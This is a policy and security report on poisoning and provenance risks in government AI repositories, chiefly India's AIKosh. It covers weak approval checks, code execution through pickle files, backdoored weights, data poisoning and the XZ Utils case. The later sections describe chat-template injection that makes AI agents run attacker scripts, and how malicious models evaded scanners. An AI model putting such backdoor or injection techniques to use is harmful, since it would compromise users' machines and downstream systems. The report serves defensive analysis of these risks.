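# Provenance and poisoning risks in government-run repositories of AI models and datasets

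## What a government AI repository is and how it can be compromised

A government AI repository is a website, run by a state body or on its behalf, from which people can download AI models and the datasets that developers use to train them. India and South Korea run large ones. Some of the material comes from ministries and other public bodies. Much of it comes from companies, universities and non-profits, and the state distributes this material under its own name. The risk is that someone adds a harmful file, a doctored model or a corrupted dataset without anyone noticing.

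A model is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from training. During training, a computer works through a large body of examples, called a dataset, and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples well enough. A dataset might be a table of rainfall by district or a few thousand hours of recorded speech. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model on their own machine or train it a little further for their own purposes, which developers call fine-tuning. "Artefact" is a common word for a model, its weights, a dataset or the code that comes with them.

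Weights are much harder to check than ordinary code. A reviewer can read a script and work out what it will do, but a file of weights is a very long list of numbers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls artefacts such as scripts "symbolic" and weights "trained", and holds that the behaviour of a trained artefact "cannot be inferred from inspection alone". Datasets are hard to check because of their size. A person can read any single row, but nobody can read all of them.

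### From upload to withdrawal

India's repository, AIKosh, opened in March 2025. Its *Terms of Use* names the IndiaAI Division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology as the host, and its *User Manual* describes the life cycle of an artefact in the repository.

Contributors to AIKosh must belong to a registered organisation. They can upload files through the browser or by secure file transfer, let AIKosh fetch files from their organisation's server, or point to an artefact on Kaggle, Hugging Face or GitHub, three commercial services where developers share data, models and code. For models, AIKosh accepts zip archives and Python scripts as well as weight files, so a model upload can be partly ordinary software.

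AIKosh then processes the files. For a table, it produces a data quality score, a preview and statistics for each column, such as the number of empty cells and the highest and lowest values. These figures help a user see whether the table is complete and usable, but they are a poor guide to tampering, since a careful forger would leave no empty cells. Once the contributor's organisation and then the platform's staff have approved the artefact, it goes live with a page that gives its name, description, licence, source organisation and number of downloads. The contributor writes most of that page, or AIKosh copies it from Hugging Face or Kaggle.

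Any registered user can download an open artefact, but needs the contributor's consent to download a restricted one. Users can also fetch datasets automatically with a personal access key, so nobody has to look at the dataset's page. When a contributor edits the files, AIKosh creates a new version, and users of a dataset can still load the old one.

Contributors can ask their organisation's administrator to approve a deletion, and AIKosh reserves the right to remove, without notice, any content that breaks its terms. Neither kind of removal affects copies that people have already downloaded or models they have trained on those copies.

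### Publishing, hosting and listing

States run these services in different ways, and the differences decide where an outsider could get in.

In the simplest arrangement, the state publishes its own material. On 17 September 2026, the National Library of Korea gave the public its first AI training data built from national documents (김, 2026, *국립중앙도서관, 국가문헌 AI 학습데이터 대국민 첫 공개*). The South Korean government plans to release 25 "high-value" public datasets for AI in 2026 and to reach 100 by 2028 (Lee, 2026, *South Korea to release 25 high-value AI public datasets this year*). Outsiders don't upload anything in this arrangement, so an attacker would have to reach the public body's own systems, its suppliers or its source material.

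That last route can be open to anyone. Bhashini, the Indian government's translation and speech platform, has more than 350 AI models. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in December 2026 that it started with no digital data for many Indian languages, so it asked the public for voluntary contributions (IANS, *Data key to take language AI to every citizen*, 2026). Models that carry the government's name were trained partly on data from volunteers. State governments now also run collection campaigns with Bhashini, some paid and some unpaid.

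South Korea's AI Hub is a mixed case, because the state runs it but private firms made some of its data. The Ministry of Science and ICT and the National Information Society Agency (NIA) have offered training data through it since 2017, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *AI Hub* (2026). In August 2026 it added 29 datasets from five teams at NAVER Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. They total 1.56 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough to train a model with 70 to 80 billion weights, as Financial News reported in *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026). The companies had built the datasets with state project money and had to hand them over as a condition of taking part. NIA and a telecoms standards body then checked the data for quality, personal data and harmful content, and removed anything with a restrictive licence,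 according to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*.

The OECD entry gives no total for AI Hub. 이 reported in *AI허브 공개 데이터 150종, 개인정보 다시 들여다본다* (2026) that the government is re-checking 150 of its datasets for personal data that an earlier round of anonymisation may have missed, so it must hold at least that many. The re-check is about privacy, not sabotage, but the government evidently does not consider one round of checks before publication sufficient.

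AIKosh is the clearest example of a state hosting other people's artefacts, and it has grown very fast. Soon after its launch it had just over 300 datasets and 150 models, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2025). *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB, gives 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026. Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data* lists the latest figures, for 2 August 2026, as 13,970 datasets, 329 models, 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads. AIKosh therefore added about 35 datasets a day between February and August. Sachdeva worries about how that pace affects quality and verification, and proposes a team of specialists to check the data. Only 56 models were added in the same period, so a team could in principle test each of them at length.

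Fewer repositories accept uploads from the general public. South Korea's general open-data portal, data.go.kr, has a page where users can register datasets to share. The page had 138 datasets in August 2026, few of them likely to matter for AI.

The third arrangement is a catalogue, in which the state lists artefacts stored on somebody else's server. South Korea is setting one up. An amendment to its AI Basic Act requires training data built in state projects to be supplied to AI Hub, and also provides for a "One-Window" service that gathers information on where public and private data are kept, as 이 reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026). AIKosh already does some of this. When a contributor adds a model from Hugging Face or a dataset from Kaggle, AIKosh copies the description and links to the original site. Its page for universities, *Bring India's national AI infrastructure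 to your campus*, gives one total for datasets and one for models, without separating files the state holds from files it only links to. The distinction matters for security because a host can't freeze, rescan or delete a file on someone else's server.

### Four ways an artefact can be bad

Software developers have long worried about their supply chain, meaning all the components in their products that other people made. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open AI models now have the same problem, and that attackers have already exploited parts of it. A repository faces four main dangers.

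The most familiar kind of compromise is malicious code in a file. Some formats for storing models can hold program code along with the numbers, and that code runs when somebody opens the file. The first victim is the person who downloads it, since the code can do anything on her machine that she can. The host may also be a victim, because it opens files to process them. AIKosh also gives its users an online notebook where they can run Python programs on its datasets and models. Code in a malicious model loaded there would run on machines that the host provides, and the damage would depend on how well the host had isolated them.

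An attacker can also publish a model under the name of an organization that did not make it, or replace the file behind a link after a reviewer has approved it. The downloader then gets something other than what she chose. The attack also harms the organization whose name the attacker used and the host, whose listing made the fake look genuine.

A backdoor is harder to detect because it is behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. Someone who downloads the model may test it for weeks without the trigger and find that it works well. The harm falls mainly on people who have never heard of the repository but who use, or are subject to, a system later built on the model.

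Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants or changes records in a dataset so that models trained on it misbehave. Again, the later users bear most of the harm, although the developer also loses the money spent on training. In India, few steps separate a public dataset from a widely used model. Sachdeva writes that the company Sarvam AI used AIKosh to train language models for Indian languages and that BharatGen, a state-backed project, used AIKosh datasets to train multilingual ones.

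Altered data can also do harm even when no AI model uses it. Lee cites NOL, a South Korean booking platform that uses data from the National Fire Agency to tell guests whether a hotel has sprinklers. If somebody changed those records, guests would be at risk.

Bad data are very hard to trace once they have spread. In late 2023, researchers at Stanford found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion samples. The material was there because of poor filtering, not deliberate poisoning. By then, developers had used the collection to build the image generator Stable Diffusion and many derived systems. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could fully list those derived systems.

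Most publicly documented attacks have occurred in the commercial sector. In the best-known case, disclosed in February 2024, about a hundred models on Hugging Face carried code that ran on any machine that loaded them. Cesarano and Monperrus open their paper with four cases, including this one, and none involves a government repository. The lack of government cases is weak evidence that government repositories are safe. AIKosh is less than two years old and its downloads still number in the tens of thousands, so it has had little chance to attract attackers or the researchers who look for them. A backdoor that works as intended also goes unnoticed, so nobody reports it.

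### What changes when the host is a state

Much of this applies to any hub, but a government host differs in a few ways, not all of which increase the risk.

People are likely to trust a government repository more than other repositories. AIKosh offers students "authentic national datasets" on a government web address, so a student might reasonably think that an official has vouched for each one. The government's own pages leave it unclear how far anyone has. In its call for contributions, IndiaAI, the mission that AIKosh belongs to, promises automated and manual validation of every artefact before publication, but under its terms of use, AIKosh "does not actively pre-screen Content".

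A government repository's users are also more likely to be public bodies. AIKosh lets government employees register separately through the state's own login service. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) reports that the Indian government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer domestic models and avoid foreign frontier systems. The article is not about AIKosh, but a national repository is an obvious place to look for a domestic model. An attacker trying to reach a ministry might therefore find a government repository a better target than a commercial hub with far more traffic.

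On the other hand, the state usually knows who its contributors are. An organisation that wants to join AIKosh must supply a tax or company registration document and the details of a supervisor or colleague, which the platform's staff check. Individuals cannot contribute on their own account; according to AIKosh's help page, only approved contributors can upload. These checks should deter casual vandals, who can open a throwaway account on a commercial hub in minutes, and they give investigators somewhere to start. They offer much less protection against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and none against a backdoored model that an honest university has fine-tuned and contributed without knowing about the backdoor.

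Liability also differs, because the rules for suing a state are different from those for suing a company and vary by country. AIKosh tries to avoid liability by providing everything "as is", making no promise that files are free of viruses, and having each user release the Government of India from liability for what they download.

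## Who approves what enters a government repository

A model needs two approvals before it is published on AIKosh. AIKosh has published a good deal about who gives these approvals, but much less about what the approvers look at. To illustrate the process, suppose a university in Pune has fine-tuned a speech recognition model for Marathi and wants to share it.

### One model's path through AIKosh

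The head of the university's language lab starts by signing in through MeriPehchaan, the Indian government's single sign-on service. According to AIKosh's user manual, a new user enters a mobile number, a one-time code and some personal details, and agrees to let the service pass her name and number to AIKosh. She is now an "Explorer", the default role, and can download artefacts but not upload them. The sign-in shows that she controls a phone and has a government login, but not where she works.

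Next she registers the university by supplying an official document and a colleague's details, which AIKosh requires from every organisation. AIKosh also checks her work email address with another code. If its staff are satisfied, they make her the university's administrator on the platform.

Under AIKosh's terms of use, organisation accounts also rely on Entity Locker, a government service that holds official documents for businesses and institutions. According to Entity Locker (2025), an organisation that wants to join must nominate an officer, supply that officer's Aadhaar card (India's national biometric ID) and one of its own tax or registration numbers, and have the officer sign an agreement electronically. These requirements would make it hard for an outsider to impersonate an organisation.

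The checks establish that the university exists and that she can act for it, but very little about whether it is good at building models or whether its computers are secure. IndiaAI wants contributors to have "relevant expertise, data capabilities, and domain competence", according to the call for contributions attached to its *Addendum to EOI dated 25th March 2025* (2025). But the only places to show expertise on the registration form in the manual are the fields for a website address and an optional LinkedIn page.

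The engineer who will do the uploading for the lab signs in, picks the university from a list, enters his job title and employee number, and asks to join as a contributor. The head of the lab looks at a short profile and accepts him. The state checks the university, but AIKosh's staff play no part in approving its contributors, as the manual describes it.

The engineer then uploads the model and fills in its page. He writes a summary of up to 160 characters and a longer free-form description, and adds tags, the authors' names, a licence, the type of model, its format and its sector. If no licence on the menu fits, he can choose "Other" or "NA". The page has no field for the existing model he started from or the data he trained it on, though a conscientious engineer would put that in the description. He can also link his model to datasets and other models on AIKosh, but under the terms of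 use such links "do not imply verification or endorsement".

When the page is complete, he clicks a button to start file processing. For a dataset, this produces the data quality score. For a model, the manual says only that "the system will start processing the file". That might include a malware scan, or it might only involve unpacking an archive and measuring its size.

Finally, the contributor asks to publish the model. The head of the lab approves the request or rejects it with a reason. If the head approves it, the request goes to AIKosh's platform administrators, and the model goes live once they approve it too.

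The administrator's approval is probably the more informed of the two, since she may know how the engineer built the model and can ask him about it, but she is also the person least likely to suspect him. A smaller organisation may have no second person to check a model. Administrators can upload models themselves, and the manual allows an organisation to have only one member on the platform. It contains no rule that somebody else must approve an administrator's own upload, so a start-up's founder could apparently submit a model and then give it the first of its two approvals.

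The manual is also a little inconsistent about the second approval. According to its chapter on contributors' rights, artefacts are published once the organisation's administrator approves them. The step-by-step instructions for browser uploads require the platform's approval too, as does AIKosh's help page, which applies the rule to every dataset and model. The help page is probably the better guide to actual practice.

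The manual also does not make clear whether anyone must approve the new version if the engineer replaces the model's files six months later. An approval that covers only the first version gives users of later versions no assurance.

### Upload routes and file formats

The engineer used his browser, which is one of several ways to submit material to AIKosh. These differ in how much AIKosh staff can see before they approve anything.

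| Route | What the contributor provides | Where the files are |
|---|---|---|
| Browser upload | The files | AIKosh |
| Secure file transfer | The files, sent with a login that AIKosh issues by email | AIKosh |
| Pull interface | An access token and web addresses from which AIKosh fetches the description and a temporary download link | Contributor's server |
| Push interface | A description and a download link, sent from the contributor's own system | Contributor's server |
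| Hugging Face import | The artefact's name on Hugging Face and an access key | Hugging Face for models; AIKosh fetches datasets |
| GitHub import | The project's name and its owner's name | GitHub |
| Kaggle import (datasets only) | The dataset's name on Kaggle | Kaggle |

If a larger contributor already has a system for sharing data, AIKosh's technical team will assess whether the repository can connect to it, and the two sides can build a dedicated pipeline.

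With a browser upload or a file transfer, AIKosh has the files and can examine them. On most other routes, the files can stay on someone else's machine, so the platform's staff may be approving a description and a link, and the linked files can change. A reviewer could download the model from the link and examine it, but the manual doesn't include this step.

The pull interface also leaves reviewers relying on the contributor's account of its own data. AIKosh calculates the column statistics for a table uploaded through the browser, but when it fetches a dataset's description from a contributor's server, the statistics and the preview's sample rows come from that server too. The manual also makes the contributor solely responsible for "data governance", including the masking of sensitive data. This is a reasonable way to connect a large ministry's archive to a national catalogue, but it leaves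 the host with very little independent evidence about what it is listing.

File formats also affect the reviewers' job. AIKosh accepts models as .safetensors files, a format designed to hold only numbers and their labels. It also accepts .pt and .bin files, and its search page has filters for PKL and Joblib. All four of these formats can carry program code, as can the zip archives and Python scripts that AIKosh accepts. Contributors choose the format from a menu of twenty options, including "Other" and "API-Based", which presumably covers models that run on the contributor's own server and that nobody can download or inspect.

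For datasets the list is tamer. It consists mostly of tables, documents, text, images, sound and video.

A host could make its reviewers' work much easier by refusing every model format that can carry code. It would then have to turn away many useful models, especially older ones, or ask contributors to convert them first. AIKosh gets only a couple of new models a week, so it could probably insist on conversion.

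### Two approvals and no pre-screening

IndiaAI's *What is AIKosh?* says that reviewers will look at "platform compliance, ethical alignment, and technical completeness". This review and the two approvals are hard to reconcile with the terms of use, which state that AIKosh "does not actively pre-screen Content".

The definition of "Content" in the site's terms covers more than the comments and articles that people post. It includes "all Artefacts" and mentions datasets, models and code by name.

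The sentence may be there mainly to limit AIKosh's legal liability. Online platforms often disclaim any duty to screen what their users post, because someone harmed by a bad file could otherwise hold them to a promise to screen. If so, the clause describes the responsibility AIKosh accepts and is a poor guide to what its staff do in practice.

Judging by the published criteria, the approvals appear to be largely administrative. Under IndiaAI's call for contributions, the evaluation committee considers whether the artefact's page is complete, the organisation is eligible, and the submission fits AIKosh's objectives and complies with the law. The committee can ask for clarification or more documents. A reviewer could check all of this without opening the file, and could then truthfully say that they had reviewed the submission but hadn't screened its contents.

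IndiaAI originally wrote its contribution criteria for datasets. Its first call, in March 2025, invited only "non-personal, anonymized, and India-specific datasets". When IndiaAI extended the invitation to models in June 2025, it declared that the existing criteria "shall also be deemed applicable to AI models". Contributors had to make sure that their submissions were original, non-infringing and properly documented. These requirements are sensible, but a backdoored model with careful documentation would meet all of them.

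There is some evidence that AIKosh also runs a more serious check. Its documentation page lists a separate "Data Onboarding SOP" (standard operating procedure), which covers checks on submitted datasets and models for "usability, structure, security, and compliance". The summary on the page doesn't specify what "security" means here, and it could refer to a virus scan or a search for personal information. The 158-page user manual doesn't mention malware scanning, backdoor tests, hashes or signatures.

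If AIKosh does run a security check on every artefact, then the sentence in its terms is wrong, or at least badly drafted, and AIKosh should change it. If it checks only some of them, it should tell users which. For now, a careful user can trust that AIKosh has confirmed who sent a file, but she can't tell whether anyone has checked its contents.

When officials talk about AIKosh's security, they usually mean access controls and confidentiality rather than checks on contributed files. The help page describes the national sign-on, access controls, encryption and a firewall. Republic World's launch report, *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces AIKosha*, lists much the same measures and adds that the minister didn't specify how AIKosh would make sure its data were ethically sourced. When an MP asked in parliament what data protection standards the platform would have, the reply, in the Ministry of Electronics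 and Information Technology's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), concerned the confidentiality of users' information. These measures make it harder for outsiders to break in or read other people's data, but they do much less to stop an approved contributor from uploading a bad file.

The number of submissions also makes it unlikely that anyone examines each dataset closely. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, counted 3,528 datasets on AIKosh on 14 November 2025. According to Sachdeva's figures, the total then grew by an average of 40 a day until August 2026. One person reviewing 40 datasets in an eight-hour day would have twelve minutes for each. AIKosh may well have a large team, but the manual does not indicate the team's size.

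Some of AIKosh's datasets probably arrive in bulk. In February 2026, one Press Information Bureau paper put the total at 7,541 and another put it at more than 9,500. If both figures are right, about 2,000 datasets went live within a few weeks. That would fit the ministry's statement to parliament that AIKosh brings together datasets "from all existing data platforms". For data that come from another government portal, the most important review may be whatever checks the original ministry did before publishing them there.

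### Admission rules in other public repositories

Other public bodies divide the work differently. Some of the examples here hold research data or administrative records and are not AI repositories, but their staff must also decide whether to accept files that somebody else made.

South Korea's AI Hub is the closest comparison. The state had paid companies to build the 29 datasets that the hub added in August 2026, so the government knew its contributors before it saw any data. Official checks then covered quality, personal data, harmful content and licences. These checks went further than anything AIKosh publicly commits to, and they require reviewers to look at the data itself. The reported criteria did not include deliberate tampering, although a reviewer checking for harmful content might notice the cruder kinds.

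India also has a repository that takes data only from government. The National Data and Analytics Platform, which the government's policy institute NITI Aayog launched in 2022, had 6,088 datasets from 53 ministries in November 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. The platform converts the data to a common structure so that users can combine datasets. Conversion isn't a security check, but it requires the host to process the contents of each table, and a file that isn't really a table would be unlikely to get through. The drawback of accepting only government data is that a university with a good Marathi speech model can't contribute it to the platform.

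The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *CDO Dataset Readiness Review V5* is a checklist for state agencies that want to share data through a state system called VLDS. It assigns responsibility for every task. For example, the deputy chief data officer, the data steward and the data owner are responsible for identifying security concerns with the agency's information security officer and working through them. The state office extracts and loads the data itself and writes the files that describe them, while AIKosh mostly leaves these jobs to contributors. The security concerns are probably about leaks of confidential records, since VLDS is for sharing data between agencies, but an official who suspected a problem with a file would also know whom to contact.

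Archives were accepting files from outside depositors long before AI repositories were. At the Archaeology Data Service, a British digital archive, a member of the curatorial and technical team assesses all incoming data, according to its *ADS ingest manual v7* (2023). Staff check that each deposit meets the archive's requirements, and the instructions to depositors cover accepted formats, documentation and a description of each file. Until the archive has finished preparing a deposit for preservation, the files stay in "Temporary Holdings" and don't count as part of the collection. This holding area is meant for good record-keeping, but it would also help with security, because staff can examine a suspicious file there before any user can download it.

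The Australian Data Archive's *Checking Files and Folders for Viruses and Malware* asks depositors to scan their files before submitting them. Depositors at the Australian National University should already have suitable software, and the archive advises everyone that even a free scanner is better than none. Scanning will catch infections that researchers don't know about, but someone who infected a file on purpose would skip the scan. AIKosh's terms have a similar weakness, because they make contributors promise that their files contain no viruses, and someone who meant to upload one would knowingly break that promise.

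AIKosh could borrow from several of these by keeping every new file in a holding area until its staff have finished reviewing it, however it arrived, and by naming the official responsible for security. Neither change would need new technology, but both would slow publication, and AIKosh's growth suggests that speed has been a priority.

### Whether it is enough to know the contributor

AIKosh's defenders could make a good case that it doesn't need to inspect files as closely as a commercial hub, which has to do so because anybody can open an account there. AIKosh's operators know who its contributors are, down to their tax numbers. When the ministry answered parliament in March 2025, just five organisations had supplied all of the platform's 150 or so models. If every supplier is a known institution with a reputation to protect, inspecting each file in detail may waste public money.

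The best-known test of that argument comes from ordinary software. XZ Utils, a free program included in most Linux systems, compresses files into .xz archives and opens them. AIKosh accepts models in this format, among others. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the program more or less alone. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the program.

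In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on affected Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, revealed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after investigating why remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then, the backdoored versions had reached the test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers use.

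The compromised versions of XZ Utils entered Linux distributions without a break-in. Packagers accepted them because they came from the right place and from a maintainer with more than two years of good work, whose real identity is unknown. The packagers trusted the source instead of inspecting the contents, as the argument for relying on identity recommends.

The comparison is imperfect because Jia Tan had a reputation but no verified identity. Nobody had asked for a tax number or a biometric ID, and AIKosh would have required both. The case is therefore strong evidence against trusting a contributor's track record, but weaker evidence against trusting someone whose identity has been verified.

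The XZ Utils attack is relevant to AIKosh because AIKosh's verification is also weak when it comes to deciding whether to trust a particular person. The platform's staff check the organisation, but the organisation's own administrator decides who may upload models in its name, and sees only a job title, an employee number and a short profile. Lasse Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, faced much the same decision about Jia Tan in 2022, and he had more information because he could read Jia Tan's code. A patient attacker could take a real job at a real company, pass every identity check truthfully, and do good work for two years before uploading a poisoned model.

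The University of Oxford's information security team doesn't treat the publisher's identity as enough either. Its checklist for staff, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, begins with whether the publisher is "a real, credible entity with traceable history". The next steps are to confirm that the files are intact and to consider how the model behaves and what risks it brings. A model from AIKosh would do well on the first check, but users would have to do the others themselves.

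Identity checks still help, most obviously by deterring attackers. Jia Tan risked only a made-up name and an email address, whereas an engineer who plants a backdoor in a model on AIKosh risks his job and possibly prison, and his employer risks its place on a government platform. The attackers who might still take that chance are the best-resourced ones, such as a foreign intelligence service that can place a real employee in a real firm and bring him home afterwards. AIKosh's checks make such an attack slower and more expensive but don't rule it out.

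The other benefit comes after an attack. In the months after Freund's discovery, people speculated a great deal about who Jia Tan was, but nobody was publicly identified. AIKosh would already have the uploader's name, phone number and employer. It could look up everything else that person had uploaded, ask the university's lab who had trained the model and on which machine, and suspend the whole organisation while it investigated.

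AIKosh's identity records can also help an attacker. The terms of use allow the platform to give a contributor the name and email address of anyone who downloads the contributor's artefact. An honest university can use this to keep in touch with the people who rely on its model, but a dishonest contributor would get a list of everyone who had downloaded a poisoned artefact, possibly including ministry officials.

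Tracing also depends on somebody noticing a problem. Freund noticed the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed his machine. A backdoor in a model's weights causes no such slowdown, because the computer does the same arithmetic for each word whether or not the weights contain one.

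## Malicious code in uploaded model and dataset files

Code hidden in a file is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a scanner can read its instructions. It is also a more immediate danger, since it can take over a machine within seconds of someone opening the file. Several model formats that AIKosh accepts can carry such code.

### Why opening a model can run a program

Most of the risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python follows when someone loads the file. Some of these instructions make Python import a function from a library and call it. A legitimate model needs a few such calls to set up the containers for its weights. But the format doesn't limit a file to harmless functions, so a pickle can also make Python delete documents or contact an attacker's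 server. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a small file that prints a taunt and then loads the expected data normally.

Documentation for software that uses pickle usually warns against loading files from untrusted sources, but pickle is still the default format for saving weights in PyTorch, a very popular library for building models. Hugging Face's first recommendation is not to use pickle, though it admits that the format "isn't going anywhere soon". Years later, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described pickle files as "a pervasive security issue".

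Scripts are a more obvious route for malicious code. Standard software can't assemble some models with unusual designs, so the contributor supplies Python files along with the weights. The loading software runs these files if the user agrees to trust them, and a user who wants the model has little choice. Datasets have had the same weakness. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face's dataset library ran any loading script that came with a dataset until the company gradually restricted the practice.

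Chat templates are less well known. A chat template is a small program that turns the conversation into one continuous text for the language model to read before each reply. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that much of the software for running models on a home computer executes the template in a restricted environment, where it can't reach the rest of the machine. The template can still add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees.

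The harm those instructions do depends on what the model is connected to. A model that only writes text might give bad advice. If the model drives an agent with permission to run commands, a hidden instruction can make the agent act on the user's machine. The security company Pillar Security described the problem in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues measured it in 2026 on 18 models and four programs for running them.

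### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file has a header that lists each block of numbers and its position, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions for the computer to run. Düzgün notes that the loading software also rejects any file that the listed blocks don't fill exactly, which leaves no room for a hidden program.

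The security company Trail of Bits audited the safetensors format for Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* also reports that files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. The speed probably persuaded many developers to switch who would not have done so for security alone.

Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights, but a model usually comes as a folder of files. Scripts and chat templates in the other files work the same way whether the weights are stored in safetensors or pickle format. Safetensors also does not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

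Converting an old model to safetensors carries a risk because somebody has to load the original file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, another security company, built a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate this risk. If contributors have to convert their models before uploading them, the risk falls on their own machines, which is reasonable because they made or chose the files.

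The scripts would still need checking, but AIKosh receives so few models that one staff member could probably read every script that comes with them.

### How a large hub scans uploads

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 and can't review them by hand. It relies on automatic checks, several of which come from outside companies.

The most familiar check is an antivirus scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time the contributor makes a change, and marks files as safe or infected. A file with neither mark is waiting for its scan, or the scan has failed. Scans can take a few minutes, so a user may download a file before the result appears. If any file is marked infected, a warning appears on the repository's page.

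The program behind this scan, ClamAV, is free and widely used. It is good at recognising the kinds of dangerous files its makers have already studied, but Hugging Face's page on pickles warns that it doesn't cover malicious pickle files. This warning may be out of date, because Cisco has since agreed to scan every public file with an updated ClamAV engine adapted to AI models. The German site KIberblick reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that the virus scan also leaves out very large files, which often contain model weights.

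Hugging Face also checks files against the malware database of VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service. Carreira and Quintero report in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that the checks cover more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. Such a database helps when an attacker reuses a known malicious program, but it is much less useful against a new one.

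Hugging Face scans pickle files by reading their instructions without executing them. The scanner lists every function that a file would import, shows the list on the model's page and highlights anything suspicious. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a "best-effort" basis and warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof". Trail of Bits' tool Fickling is stricter, because it can block every function that is not on an approved list. Harmless models that use unlisted functions will then fail to load, which is a bigger problem for a hub with millions of models than for one with 329.

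Two companies' scanners examine the code more closely, but they use different criteria for flagging it. Protect AI's Guardian covers several formats besides pickle, as well as archives that write files where they shouldn't when unpacked. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", since attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds and tries to determine whether it is malicious because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, code inside model weights often turns out to be harmless. JFrog's approach should produce fewer false alarms but miss some malicious code that is well disguised.

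Another scan looks for passwords and access keys that contributors accidentally left in their files. It mainly protects contributors, but it also helps downloaders, because someone with a stolen key could upload files in the contributor's name.

Both attackers and security researchers have got malicious files past these scanners.

Even so, when AIKosh lists a model that stays on Hugging Face, Hugging Face scans the files after every change and publishes the results. When a contributor uploads a model directly to AIKosh, users can't learn from the published documents whether anyone has scanned it. So although the state has less control over linked models, they may be better checked than uploaded ones.

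### What people have found since 2024

In early 2024, JFrog found about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, which is the best-known discovery of this kind and one of the oldest. Of these models, 95% used PyTorch. One tried to open a connection that would have let someone control the victim's computer remotely. That model and many of the others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them as experiments. Either way, the code was real, and a person who loaded one of these models had no way of knowing whether its author meant well.

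In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more malicious models, which Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the model examined looked like a proof of concept, a trial of a technique rather than an attack on a specific target.

Protect AI reported much larger numbers. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The Next Web (2026) cites these figures to argue that the problem of malicious models "has scaled".

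Protect AI's figures don't show that most of the models it flagged were attacks. The company counts anything that could run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose, so an honest researcher's old pickle file can add to the total. It also counts each issue separately, and flagged models average about seven issues each. If each flagged model has its own repository, Protect AI flagged roughly one repository in 27. If most of those had been attacks, victims would surely have reported them.

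Individual finds since then have been few, but some were worrying. On 30 March 2026 a researcher who publishes as halaali198 found a file disguised as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. It contained no real weights, only code that gave a remote operator control of the machine. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the researcher reports that the file had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. At that point every scanner had either found no issue or not yet finished. A few weeks later, a fake copy of an OpenAI release was downloaded more than 200,000 times before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

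The most thorough search so far took place on 26 November 2026. Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, from two accounts. All five used GGUF, a format that packs a language model into a single file for use on a personal computer. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of them by the next day.

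Two of the five models contained a Windows program that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. To start it, a user had to load the model and then run a command that appeared in its answers. The attacker had put the command there by changing the chat template. The other three models' templates were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

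The claim of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is too strong. As Düzgün acknowledges in the article, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and one person or automated system can account for many. The number of infected machines is unknown, and it could be very small because loading the files was not enough to cause an infection.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the poisoned files while they were live. Düzgün found them by analysing 572,184 chat templates and looking for data that did not belong in a model file. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one remained on another service.

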